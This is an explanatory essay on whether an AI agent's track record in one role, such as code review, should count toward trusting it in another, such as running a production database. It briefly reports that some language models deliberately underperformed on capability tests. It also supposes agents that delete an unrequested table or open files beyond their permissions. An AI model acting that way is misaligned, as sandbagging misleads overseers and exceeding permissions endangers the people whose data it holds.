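# Role-specific trust for AI systems: whether reputation in one task should transfer to another

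## What it means to trust an AI agent in a role

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks. It reads files, runs programs, calls other software and acts on the results. It consists of a language model, instructions, tools, a memory and a set of permissions. Agents already debug code, write patches and audit software for security holes, and some open platforms offer agents from many suppliers for the same task. The *delegator* is the person or AI system that decides whether to give a task to a particular agent. The obvious evidence for that decision is the agent's past performance, and a record of that performance that others can consult is the agent's *reputation*.

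A *role* is a kind of work with its own mix of tasks, tools, permissions and consequences of failure. An AI agent with a long track record in one role may have none in the role that a delegator needs to fill. The delegator then has to decide how much *transfer* to allow, meaning how far results from one role should count when judging the agent for another.

### Two candidates for one job

Suppose a company wants an agent to run its production database, the live store of data on which its customers' service depends. It has two candidates, both invented here, with these records:

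| | Code reviews | Reviewed correctly | Database jobs | Done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 190 (95%) | 0 | – |
| Agent B | 60 | 51 (85%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |

Agent A is the better reviewer by ten percentage points, and its reviewing record is more than three times as long. Only Agent B has *direct evidence*, meaning results from the role the company is filling, but that evidence comes from just five jobs.

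A code reviewer checks a proposed change to a program for bugs and security holes, then approves it or sends it back. A mistaken review lets a fault through or holds up good code, but automated tests and often a second reader usually check the code before it reaches customers, and programmers can withdraw a bad change once they find it. A database administrator makes backups, alters the structure of tables, speeds up slow queries and decides who may see which data. This work happens on the live system, with the power to change and delete data, so mistakes take effect immediately. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists deleting a database and executing a financial trade as examples of irreversible tasks, which it argues need stricter controls than drafting an email. A backup limits the loss, unless the agent that deleted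 the data also managed the backups.

The two roles overlap. A reviewer that spots a dangerous database command in someone else's code has shown part of the knowledge an administrator needs. So Agent A's 200 reviews probably give the company some evidence of how well it would do as an administrator, but it is hard to say how much.

### Trust has an object

On the usual philosophical account, the question "Can we trust Agent A?" is incomplete because it doesn't say what we would trust the agent to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people rarely trust one another completely. Trust generally has three parts, in that one party trusts another to do something, a formulation the entry takes from the political theorist Russell Hardin. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier had earlier described the third part as a valued thing that one party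 trusts another *with*. She reasons that nobody can look after everything they value alone, so we have to let others close enough to help, which also puts them in a position to do harm. When the company moves an agent from reviewing to administration, the two parties stay the same, but the third part changes because the agent now has access to the customers' data.

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) calls this third part the scope of trust. In its example, Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair cars. This doesn't mean Alice should trust Eric with her child, or even with her own car. Jøsang is writing about chains of recommendation between people, but trust fails to carry over because the scopes differ, and they differ just as much when a single agent changes jobs.

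Under the three-part analysis, a delegator can trust an agent to review code without trusting it to run a database. That alone doesn't make a record in one role worthless as evidence for the other. Whether the evidence transfers depends on facts about the agents and tasks. For example, it is reasonable to expect a mechanic who is good with cars to be able to repair a motorcycle.

Baier herself conceded that the analysis distorts some cases. Karen Jones, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, argues that it misses "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Neither objection matters much for delegation, where the delegator can name a specific task.

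A harder question is whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on it. Baier holds that trust is reliance on another's good will, which is why a person we trusted can betray us while an alarm clock can only disappoint us. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust, and it is far from clear that an AI agent could supply it. A delegator can choose between two agents without settling this, because the choice requires only a willingness to rely on an agent for a given task. This thinner sense of trust is close to what Jones has called the "risk-assessment" view. Even so, it involves some exposure to harm. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party. A company that approves each of an agent's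 commands by hand accepts little of that vulnerability, so it is hardly trusting the agent.

### Competence and conduct

Mayer and his two co-authors, who study management, also asked what makes someone worth trusting. Earlier researchers had proposed lists of one to ten characteristics, which Mayer's group reduced to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means the skills that let a person have influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit. They give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé without having to. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

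Benevolence and integrity are awkward to apply to software. A delegator has no good way to observe whether an agent is attached to the company, and can observe little of its principles. But the delegator can observe the agent's behaviour, so for AI agents the three factors reduce to two. *Competence* is how well an agent can do a task when it tries. *Conduct* is whether it stays honest, including about what it did, and keeps to its instructions and permissions. The definition of competence includes "when it tries" because a bad result can come from a weak agent or from a capable one that held back. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced language models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

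An agent can also be skilled and well-meaning but untrustworthy in its role. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well, and he may paint beautifully, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter because he took charge of more than the parents gave him. An agent oversteps in the same way if it is told to speed up a slow query and, on its own initiative, also deletes a table it thinks is unused. Agent A's 190 correct reviews would not reveal this tendency, because they record only its verdicts, and an agent can reach a correct verdict after opening files it had no permission to read.

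Mayer and colleagues treat ability and integrity differently, which matters for whether trust should transfer. They define ability as specific to a domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with technical work and still not let that analyst make first contact with an important customer. They put no such limit on integrity, and they count consistent past actions and credible reports from others as evidence of it. If AI agents were like human employees in this respect, a clean record of conduct would carry over from reviewing to database work more readily than a high success rate. This is a conjecture drawn from human organisations, and an agent's conduct could easily depend on its tools and the shortcuts they allow.

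### Reputation, trust and permission

A reputation is a record, trust is an attitude that a delegator forms after looking at that record, and a permission is a setting in a computer system. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets according to context. An agent with a high overall reputation can still fall below the threshold for a particular high-stakes task. Jøsang illustrates the difference with the sentence "I trust you despite your bad reputation," whose speaker knows something that the public record does not contain. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2016) use the terms differently in *Reputation*, a review of the field, reserving "trust" for what a party concludes from its own experience and "reputation" for what it learns from the reports of others.

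A delegator's estimate of an agent's reliability does not settle whether to depend on it, because the delegator must also consider the alternatives. Jøsang gives the example of an old rope that a person thinks might snap. The person refuses to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but does so in a real fire because the alternative is worse, even though their estimate of the rope's strength has not changed. Similarly, the company might reject Agent B for the database role today and accept it next month on the same record because the company's only human administrator has left.

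AI delegators can notice evidence about a partner and still misjudge how much to rely on that partner. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave language models pairs of histories about a partner and compared the models' choices with those that minimised expected cost. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice between the two histories in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31. For example, after a partner had succeeded, it paid for a more protective contract than the situation called for.

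The company sets permissions last. It can let an agent read, change or delete data in the database, and can grant each permission permanently or for an hour. Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for routine, reversible work, and a sufficiently high reputation score is one possible basis for granting them. For high-stakes work, they want access to last only as long as the task, with a human's approval where appropriate. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a proposed design for marketplaces of software agents, includes a "policy engine" that uses an agent's record to determine how much access to data and tools it should have. Automating this step saves effort, but it also makes a badly chosen score more harmful. If the engine uses only a general success rate, Agent A could get access to the production database because of a 95 percent success rate earned entirely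 by reading code.

### From past results to a score

A reputation system collects the results of past jobs and boils them down to a number. The simplest systems, as Taylor and colleagues explain, take the average rating. Where each job either succeeds or fails, a common alternative comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online commerce. They treat an agent's chance of success as an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. Before any results come in, every value in that range is equally likely. Each success then shifts the weight of probability upward and each failure shifts it downward, along a family of curves that statisticians call beta distributions. After *r* successes and *s* failures the curve is the beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, and the score is its mean:

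$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2} = \frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{jobs}+2}$$

For Agent A's reviews this gives (190 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 191/202, or about 0.946, slightly below the raw success rate of 0.95. The formula in effect starts every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with no record therefore scores 1/2, and a short record keeps the score closer to 1/2 than a long record with the same success rate. In Jøsang and Ismail's own example, seven successes and one failure yield 0.8, compared with a raw rate of 0.875. The width of the curve matters as well as its mean. The standard deviation is about 0.016 for Agent A's 200 reviews and about 0.12 for the eight-job record, so the shorter record leaves a much wider range of plausible success rates.

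Read literally, 0.946 is the estimated chance that Agent A gets its next job right, provided that job is like the ones in the count. Jøsang and Ismail relax this condition a little by giving older results less weight, since an agent's behaviour may change over time. But Taylor and colleagues point out that age can be the wrong test of relevance, because an old result from the same kind of situation may be worth more than a recent one from a different kind. The formula doesn't determine which results are relevant, so someone has to decide which jobs to count in *r* and *s* before applying it.

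### Four answers

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) shows that three of the main answers are one formula with different values of what may be called the *borrowing weight*. This is the fraction at which a result from another role counts, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). With one reputation for all roles, the weight is 1, so every result enters a single *overall score* and Agent A's reviews count in full toward the database job. With a separate record for each role, the approach of Chishti and colleagues, the weight is 0, so the company judges both agents on database work alone. With partial transfer, the weight falls in between and depends on how strongly success in the two roles has been correlated. The remaining answer is not to rely on agent reputation at all, because an operator can replace an agent's model, instructions or tools while keeping its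 name, and to rely instead on checks and limits on each task for safety.

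## One reputation for all roles: the argument from general capability

With a borrowing weight of 1, code reviews count in full toward the database job. Agent A then has 190 successes in 200 jobs, and Agent B has 55 in 65. The beta formula gives them overall scores of 0.946 and 0.836, so the company hires Agent A.

A serious argument for using one reputation across roles is that an AI agent usually brings the same model to each of them. When an operator moves Agent A from reviewing to administration, the instructions, tools and permissions change, but the neural network that read the code now writes the database commands. If Agent A reviewed well because it can follow a long chain of consequences, it still has that ability when it works out what a command will do to a table. A single score also uses all the evidence. If the company counted only database work, it would give Agent A a score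 of 1/2 and ignore the agent's 200 reviews.

The argument depends on the empirical claim that agents which do well in one role tend to do well in others. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, because researchers can test many models on the same tasks. These benchmarks measure competence, so they don't show whether good conduct carries over.

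### How closely scores move together

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and negative when high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is 1 when both tests rank them in the same order.

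If many tests correlate with one another, a single number can summarise much of the difference between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others. Spearman proposed that a common ability, now known as the general factor, lay behind these scores. A simple way to look for a general factor is to compute the first principal component, the weighted total of all the test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In human test batteries, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of that variation.

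For AI models the figure is often higher. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", imitate paid work such as professional assignments and multi-step banking tasks. The other eight cover areas such as science, coding and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, every pair correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. The 0.79 and the 79.4 percent are nearly equivalent, since 12 tests that all correlated at exactly 0.79 would give a first component of (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81 percent. More important for a delegator, the economic benchmarks correlated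 with the other eight almost as strongly as with one another.

Zhu then ran a test close to the company's own problem. He hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81 percent under ridge regression, a linear method. This reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. A second linear method gave almost the same gain. Under two methods built from decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods also predicted less accurately from the plain average, so the linear result deserves more weight, but 96 models is a small sample for settling the question.

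On either reading, one index provides most of the predictive power, which is good evidence for an overall score. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the eleven predictors always included the three other economic benchmarks. Zhu did not run the harder test of withholding all four economic benchmarks at once, which would be closer to predicting an agent's performance in its first real job from examinations alone.

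Dividing tasks more finely reveals more exceptions. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects. They estimated a general ranking of the models and a ranking for each subject. Most subject rankings followed the general one closely, with rank correlations above 0.98 for many subjects in medicine, law and history. The correlation was only 0.697 for a subject called global facts and 0.442 for college mathematics. The near-perfect matches are partly due to the method, which penalises subject rankings for departing from the general one, so the large departures are more striking because they appeared despite the penalty. When the researchers forced all subjects to share one ordering, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places.

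The models in that study came from an archived leaderboard, and about 98 percent were community-made variants of a few base models, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents. The pattern is still a problem for an overall score, because a delegator can't tell from the score whether database administration is like medicine, where the general ranking is nearly all they need, or like college mathematics.

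*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible structures using more than 4,000 models from an open leaderboard. One structure had only a general factor, and another added a separate factor for each benchmark. The study measured how often each structure rated a held-out correct answer as more probable than a held-out wrong one. The general factor alone did so 90 percent of the time, and the combination 95 percent. Separate factors without a general factor also reached 95 percent, but did worst at explaining why the benchmarks correlate. So when a model already has plenty of results on a benchmark, its general ability adds little to the prediction. The general factor is most useful when there are no results, as in Agent A's case.

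### What a correlation of 0.79 is worth

Suppose that skill at reviewing and skill at database work correlate at 0.79, Zhu's average. Nobody knows the true figure for these two roles, but the arithmetic shows how much a strong correlation can do. It measures each agent's skill in standard deviations above or below the average agent, and it assumes that skill follows a bell curve in both roles. If an agent stands $z$ standard deviations above average in reviewing, then

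$$\text{expected standing in database work} = 0.79\,z, \qquad \text{remaining spread} = \sqrt{1-0.79^2} \approx 0.61$$

An agent two standard deviations above average as a reviewer should therefore be about 1.58 above average as an administrator, give or take 0.61. It is very unlikely to be worse than the average administrator, since it would have to fall short of that estimate by more than two and a half times the 0.61 spread. If two agents are picked at random, the better reviewer would also be the better administrator about 79 percent of the time. This is a lot of help to a company that has to cut a hundred candidates down to ten, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

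More reviews don't reduce the remaining spread of 0.61. The company can estimate Agent A's reviewing skill quite precisely from 200 reviews, and more precisely still from 20,000, but neither number reduces the uncertainty about how far the agent's database skill departs from its reviewing skill. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for test scores. Their error bound for full pooling has two parts. One shrinks as the total number of questions grows, provided there are enough models. The other is the greatest departure of any subject from the general ranking, and it stays the same size.

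In their simulations of 100 models and 18 subjects, with 50 to 100 questions per subject, scoring each subject in isolation gave much larger errors than sharing information between subjects. Full pooling was as accurate as a more cautious form of sharing when the subjects were alike, but less accurate when they differed more. An overall score therefore works best when records are short and roles are similar. The beta formula ignores differences between roles. It treats Agent A's 200 reviews as if they were 200 database jobs and gives a standard deviation of about 0.016, which is far too small if the success rates in the two roles can differ.

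### Newer models are better at almost everything

Benchmarks correlate partly because models improve over time. A model from 2026 will usually beat a model from 2023 at mathematics, programming and law. A leaderboard that includes both will therefore show a correlation between all the tests, even if scores on different tests are unrelated among models released in the same month.

Zhu estimated that release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor (an R² of 0.505). A forecast that used only release date and model size explained 46 percent of the variance in the economic benchmarks. When Zhu removed the trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for that change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible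 with no effect as well as a very large one. Similarly, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on an earlier leaderboard seemed to stand in for model size.

AI models do improve in general capability, and a newer model that is better at everything deserves a better reputation in every role. An overall score is a reasonable way to choose between that model and an old one. But a company hiring today will mostly see agents that run on recent models, so Zhu recommends that buyers compare models released around the same time.

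Krakauer analysed models within such periods, using four well-known tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the following months, and 64 percent among four models released from September 2024 onward. The mean correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.43 across the three groups. Krakauer takes this to mean that models have begun to specialise, especially since models that reason at length before answering arrived.

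The last figure is weak evidence. Four models and four completely unrelated tests would give a first component of around 60 percent by chance, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. A more reliable result comes from 19 models with scores on five tests, where removing the trend over time cut the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent. After this adjustment, scores on school arithmetic problems and short programming tasks still correlated at 0.90, but arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47. A good general ranking can therefore hide large differences in how well performance on one task predicts performance on another.

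### Why similar agents are harder to rank

In Krakauer's data, the first component accounted for 93 percent of the variance among 22 models pooled from all periods, but only 64 percent among the newest models on the same four tests. Specialisation might explain some of that gap, but correlations also fall whenever one compares only agents of similar strength, even if the agents themselves haven't changed.

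In basketball, for example, taller people probably score more points across the whole adult population. Among professional players, height predicts scoring much less, and shooting and speed account for more of the difference. Height still helps professionals just as much, but it varies less among them because nearly all of them are tall.

The same happens with agents. Let $r$ be the correlation between two roles across the whole market, and let $u$ be the spread of reviewing skill on the company's shortlist, as a fraction of the spread in the whole market. If the company drew up the shortlist by reviewing skill, a standard statistical formula gives the correlation within it:

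$$r_{\text{shortlist}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The numerator shrinks with the spread in reviewing skill, while the part of database skill that reviewing cannot predict stays as large as it was. Starting again from 0.79, the results are:

| Spread of reviewing skill on the shortlist | Correlation with database skill | Chance that the better of two reviewers is the better administrator |
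|---|---|---|
| Same as the whole market | 0.79 | 79% |
| Half | 0.54 | 68% |
| A quarter | 0.31 | 60% |

With a quarter of the original spread, choosing the better reviewer by overall score is only modestly more reliable than tossing a coin. An overall score therefore works well for drawing up a shortlist but is much less useful for choosing from it. Direct evidence becomes more valuable at that stage because most of the remaining difference between candidates is specific to the role.

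Saturation further weakens the correlation between tests. A test saturates when most good models score close to the maximum, as has happened on many older benchmarks. The small differences that remain come more from luck and faulty questions than from skill, and chance differences on one test don't correlate with chance differences on another. Reputation has the same problem. If every serious reviewing agent gets between 94 and 96 percent of its reviews right, ranking them by success rate won't help much in predicting how well they review, let alone how well they work with databases.

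How this affects Agents A and B depends on how other agents in the market score, which the company doesn't know. Their gap of ten percentage points as reviewers is moderate if most agents score between 60 and 99 percent. But if nearly all agents score above 90 percent, Agent A is ordinary and Agent B is unusually weak, so the company has more reason to doubt Agent B than to be impressed by Agent A.

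### A high rank can go with a low success rate

Even with a perfect correlation, the company would not know how often an agent succeeds in the new role. Correlation reflects only the order of agents and the relative distances between them. If every agent's success rate in database work were exactly half its success rate in reviewing, the two rates would correlate at 1, but Agent A would fail at database work more than half the time.

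The standings in the earlier calculation have the same limitation. An agent expected to stand 1.58 standard deviations above the average administrator might be excellent or dangerous, depending on the average. If the average agent completes 90 percent of database jobs correctly, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the agent's expected success rate is 90 + 1.58 × 3, or about 95 percent. If the average is 40 percent and the standard deviation is 10 points, the expected rate is about 56 percent. The correlation and the agent's standing are the same in both cases, but no sensible company would give the agent in the second case unsupervised access to its customers' data.

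In the study by Xie and colleagues, more than half the models gave the right answer on each marketing question, while fewer than half did on most of the high school mathematics questions. Yet the ranking of models in each subject followed the general ranking fairly well, at 0.994 for marketing and 0.886 for high school mathematics. The best models were mostly the same in both subjects, though their success rates were very different.

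OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides comparable figures for real tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave its coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results, which cover August to mid-October. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent could be the best available at both kinds of work and still fail three times out of four at the second. The contrast somewhat resembles the company's decision, since monitoring is mostly inspection and the serving code is part of a working system.

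These estimates come from everyday use, where the researchers chose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warns about this when comparing success rates over time, and it could also affect the gap between kinds of task. If researchers gave agents only the easy monitoring jobs and the hardest serving code, the figures would exaggerate the difference. But 54 percentage points is a large gap, and a delegator has to handle whatever mix of tasks arrives.

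That mix also makes an overall score hard to interpret. An agent that succeeds at exactly these two rates would have an overall success rate of about 74 percent if nine in ten of its jobs were monitoring, but about 30 percent if nine in ten were serving code. An agent can be better than a rival at both tasks and still get a lower overall score because it took more of the hard jobs. A system that rewards high overall scores therefore gives operators a reason to avoid difficult work.

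A delegator needs to know how agents in general perform in the new role to turn a rank into a success rate. A marketplace with thousands of database jobs on record could use their average to estimate the success rate of an agent that has never done one. The company has only Agent B's five jobs to go on, so it cannot make this estimate with any precision.

Changing the form of a task can also shift success rates. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, then gave ten models puzzles adapted from human psychological tests. In one, the model searches numbered boxes for hidden tokens and has to keep track of where it has looked. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as pictures, and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description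 that contained no new information. Newer models may well handle the pictures better, but an agent that changes roles often meets new tools and formats, and a general score earned with one set may not hold for another.

A further problem is that the benchmark evidence compares models, while a delegator chooses between whole agents. The leaderboard that Zhu used puts every model through the same testing software, so that differences in score come from the models. An agent's instructions, tools and memory also affect how well it works. If Agents A and B ran on the same model, their general capability would be the same, and the ten-point difference between them as reviewers would have to come from luck, the jobs each was given or how their operators had set them up. Better instructions for reading code could account for the whole difference, and those instructions would not help with a backup.

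## A separate record for each role

With a borrowing weight of 0, Agent A's 200 code reviews no longer count, and its score falls to 1/2. Agent B's four successes in five database jobs give it a score of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71. The company hires Agent B, though it would hire Agent A if it used a single overall score.

One argument for this policy is that, without a measured correlation between the two roles, any weight the company gives the old record is partly a guess. If it ignores a record that would have transferred, it wastes some time and money testing a good agent, but if it counts one that doesn't transfer, it may lose its customers' data. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but this is only an average tendency, and an agent with an excellent record can still have a serious fault that nothing in its old role would trigger.

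### A fault that the old role could not trigger

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into the launch sequence, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had a good record on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Both rockets measured their orientation and movement with nearly the same unit, running nearly the same software. One routine in it aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need this. The engineers still kept the routine, and the Board presumed they did so because they thought it unwise to change software that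 had worked well on Ariane 4.

The routine calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

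A hundred more successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have exposed this fault, because on that rocket's flight path the number could not reach the limit. Agent A's record could have a similar gap, because reviewing never tests what an agent does when a command stalls halfway through altering a table customers are using.

But the accident doesn't show that the Ariane 4 record was worthless. The immediate failure was a missing test. In 1992 the project decided to leave the real units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. The Board accepted the reasons as technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A ground test with Ariane 5's expected flight path would have revealed the problem. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's response to the inquiry, the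 programme planned to correct the unit, switch off the routine after lift-off and test the electronics on real trajectories. It seems reasonable to start from equipment with a good record, as long as it is still tested for the new job.

### Good salespeople who became worse managers

Promotions offer far more evidence than a single rocket accident about how often a good record misleads. A firm that promotes its best worker to manager is using a record in one role to fill another. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) followed 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to manager. The Peter Principle is the idea that firms promote people who excel in their current job at the expense of those who would manage best.

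The three economists measured a manager's quality by how the same subordinates' sales changed when they moved to or from that manager, after allowing for conditions at the firm that month. This method gives managers no credit for inheriting a strong team. Doubling a worker's sales was associated with a 32 percent higher chance of promotion in a given month. But among workers who were promoted, doubling their earlier sales was associated with a 6.1 percent fall in each subordinate's sales. Firms would have chosen better among these workers by ignoring past sales than by giving those sales any positive weight.

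The comparison has a selection problem. Firms may have promoted weak sellers only when they had other strengths that made them unusually good managers. To address this, the economists also examined workers who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. Among these workers, too, the better sellers made worse managers. The economists estimate that a policy aimed only at choosing good managers would have raised average managerial quality by 30 percent.

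They don't conclude that the firms were making a mistake, because the hope of promotion also motivates people to sell. This defence is weaker for AI agents. Agent A doesn't need the prospect of a database job to review code carefully, although its operator might invest more in its reviewing if success there opened up other markets.

One result suggests that performance in the old role can still be informative. Workers who had shared their sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms did not consistently favour them for promotion. A firm with a strict rule against transfer would have ignored this evidence along with the sales figures. Similarly, the company might learn little from Agent A's overall 95 percent but a good deal from its reviews of code that alters a database.

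### AgentReputation: one card per kind of work

In the marketplace design by Chishti and colleagues, no result from one kind of work counts toward another. The process begins when someone checks a finished task. The system then stores an "evidence event" with seven fields, shown here for an imaginary database job:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent did the work | Agent B |
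| Task | The job | Restore a table from a backup |
| Regime | What the check covers, its method and the conditions for success | A program compares the restored table with the original, and every row must match |
| Outcome | The result of the check | Success |
| Strength | How informative the check is and how hard it is to cheat | Automated test |
| Timestamp | When it happened | 3 November |
| Integrity | Any later dispute, reversal or penalty | None |

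The strength field records the rank of the check. In the paper's example, the ranks from lowest to highest are static analysis (a program inspects code without running it), automated tests, and review by an expert who actively tries to find faults. A delegator can then ask how many tasks of a certain type an agent completed under a certain kind of check.

The system next groups the events into "reputation cards", one for each kind of work, such as debugging or security auditing. Each card shows the agent's success rate, the quality of the checks and how recent the results are. In scoring a card, the system gives more weight to recent results and to results from stronger checks. It can also directly lower the score after an integrity violation. The ranking of checks puts an expert review above an automated test, but a delegator also needs to know how much more weight to give the review. Chishti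 and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Finally, the policy engine reads the card for the job on offer. It ranks the candidates, sets their access to data and tools, and determines how strictly to check their work. It can also vary the collateral, a deposit that an agent loses if it performs badly.

The paper's example is close to the company's choice. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, according to automated tests. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks at 88 percent and 30 security audits at 85 percent, and experts checked the audits by hand. A client wants an audit of a smart contract, a blockchain program that in this case controls $10 million. Pooling the results would give α 92 percent and β about 87 percent, so an overall score would favour α.

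The policy engine ignores the debugging and looks for security audits reviewed by experts. Even if α had also done ten audits checked only by automated scanners, it would have little evidence of the required kind. The engine could reject α or require a large deposit from it, while β would need only the standard deposit. If β then found real vulnerabilities and experts confirmed them, its security card would improve. Agent α could build its own security card by doing less critical audits under expert review.

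Choosing β seems right, but the example makes the choice easy by giving β both the relevant experience and the stronger checks. If experts had instead checked α's 500 debugging tasks and only scanners had checked β's 30 audits, neither agent would have the evidence the job requires, and the framework offers no way to decide which shortfall is worse.

Chishti and colleagues also justify ignoring α's debugging by stating that performance in one domain does not indicate performance in another. That is too strong as a general claim about competence, because scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated. A more defensible reason is that nobody knows how much debugging skill carries over to auditing, and $10 million is a lot to risk on a guess. AgentReputation is an untested conceptual design, so there is no evidence yet on whether people would choose better agents using its cards than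 using an overall score.

### Credentials and labels

Tomašev and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's framework, also propose moving away from a single score. In one of their options, an agent's reputation is a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering a specific skill or context. A credential is a digital statement with a cryptographic signature, so anyone can check who issued it and whether it has been altered. A delegator could search for agents with a credential in legal translation from, for example, a respected AI consortium. The company could ask for a credential in database administration.

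An issuer can examine an agent before its first paid job, so an agent can earn a credential without a track record. But the company then depends on the issuer's judgement. Under this proposal, other agents can issue credentials. Tomašev and colleagues note in their discussion of permissions that an agent may be able to do a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents can. A credential from such an agent would be worth little, even if its signature were secure.

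Some agents already receive ratings with labels. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), let clients add an optional identifier for the skill the agent had used. In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the registry stores two tags with each score and has a function that averages only the scores with a chosen tag. In principle, a delegator could use this function to look up an agent's average for database work alone. However, the standard lets developers choose the tags, and clients can leave them blank.

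The registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026, and clients use the tags. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, collected 980 ratings of the first 10,000 registered agents and found a first tag on 930 of those ratings. But common tags such as "liveness" (roughly, whether the agent is running), "trust" and "quality" describe an agent without identifying the kind of work it did, so an average for "quality" could still mix code reviews with database jobs.

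Even a well-chosen tag doesn't make ratings comparable. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, analysed more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. On Ethereum, 19 ratings had the tag "review". Their median was 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some clients scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Most agents also have few ratings to divide by role. Rated agents averaged only 2.0 ratings each on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, and Xiong and colleagues flagged most of the reviewers as coordinated fake accounts. A delegator who excluded those accounts and kept only the ratings for one role would often have none left.

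### What five jobs can show

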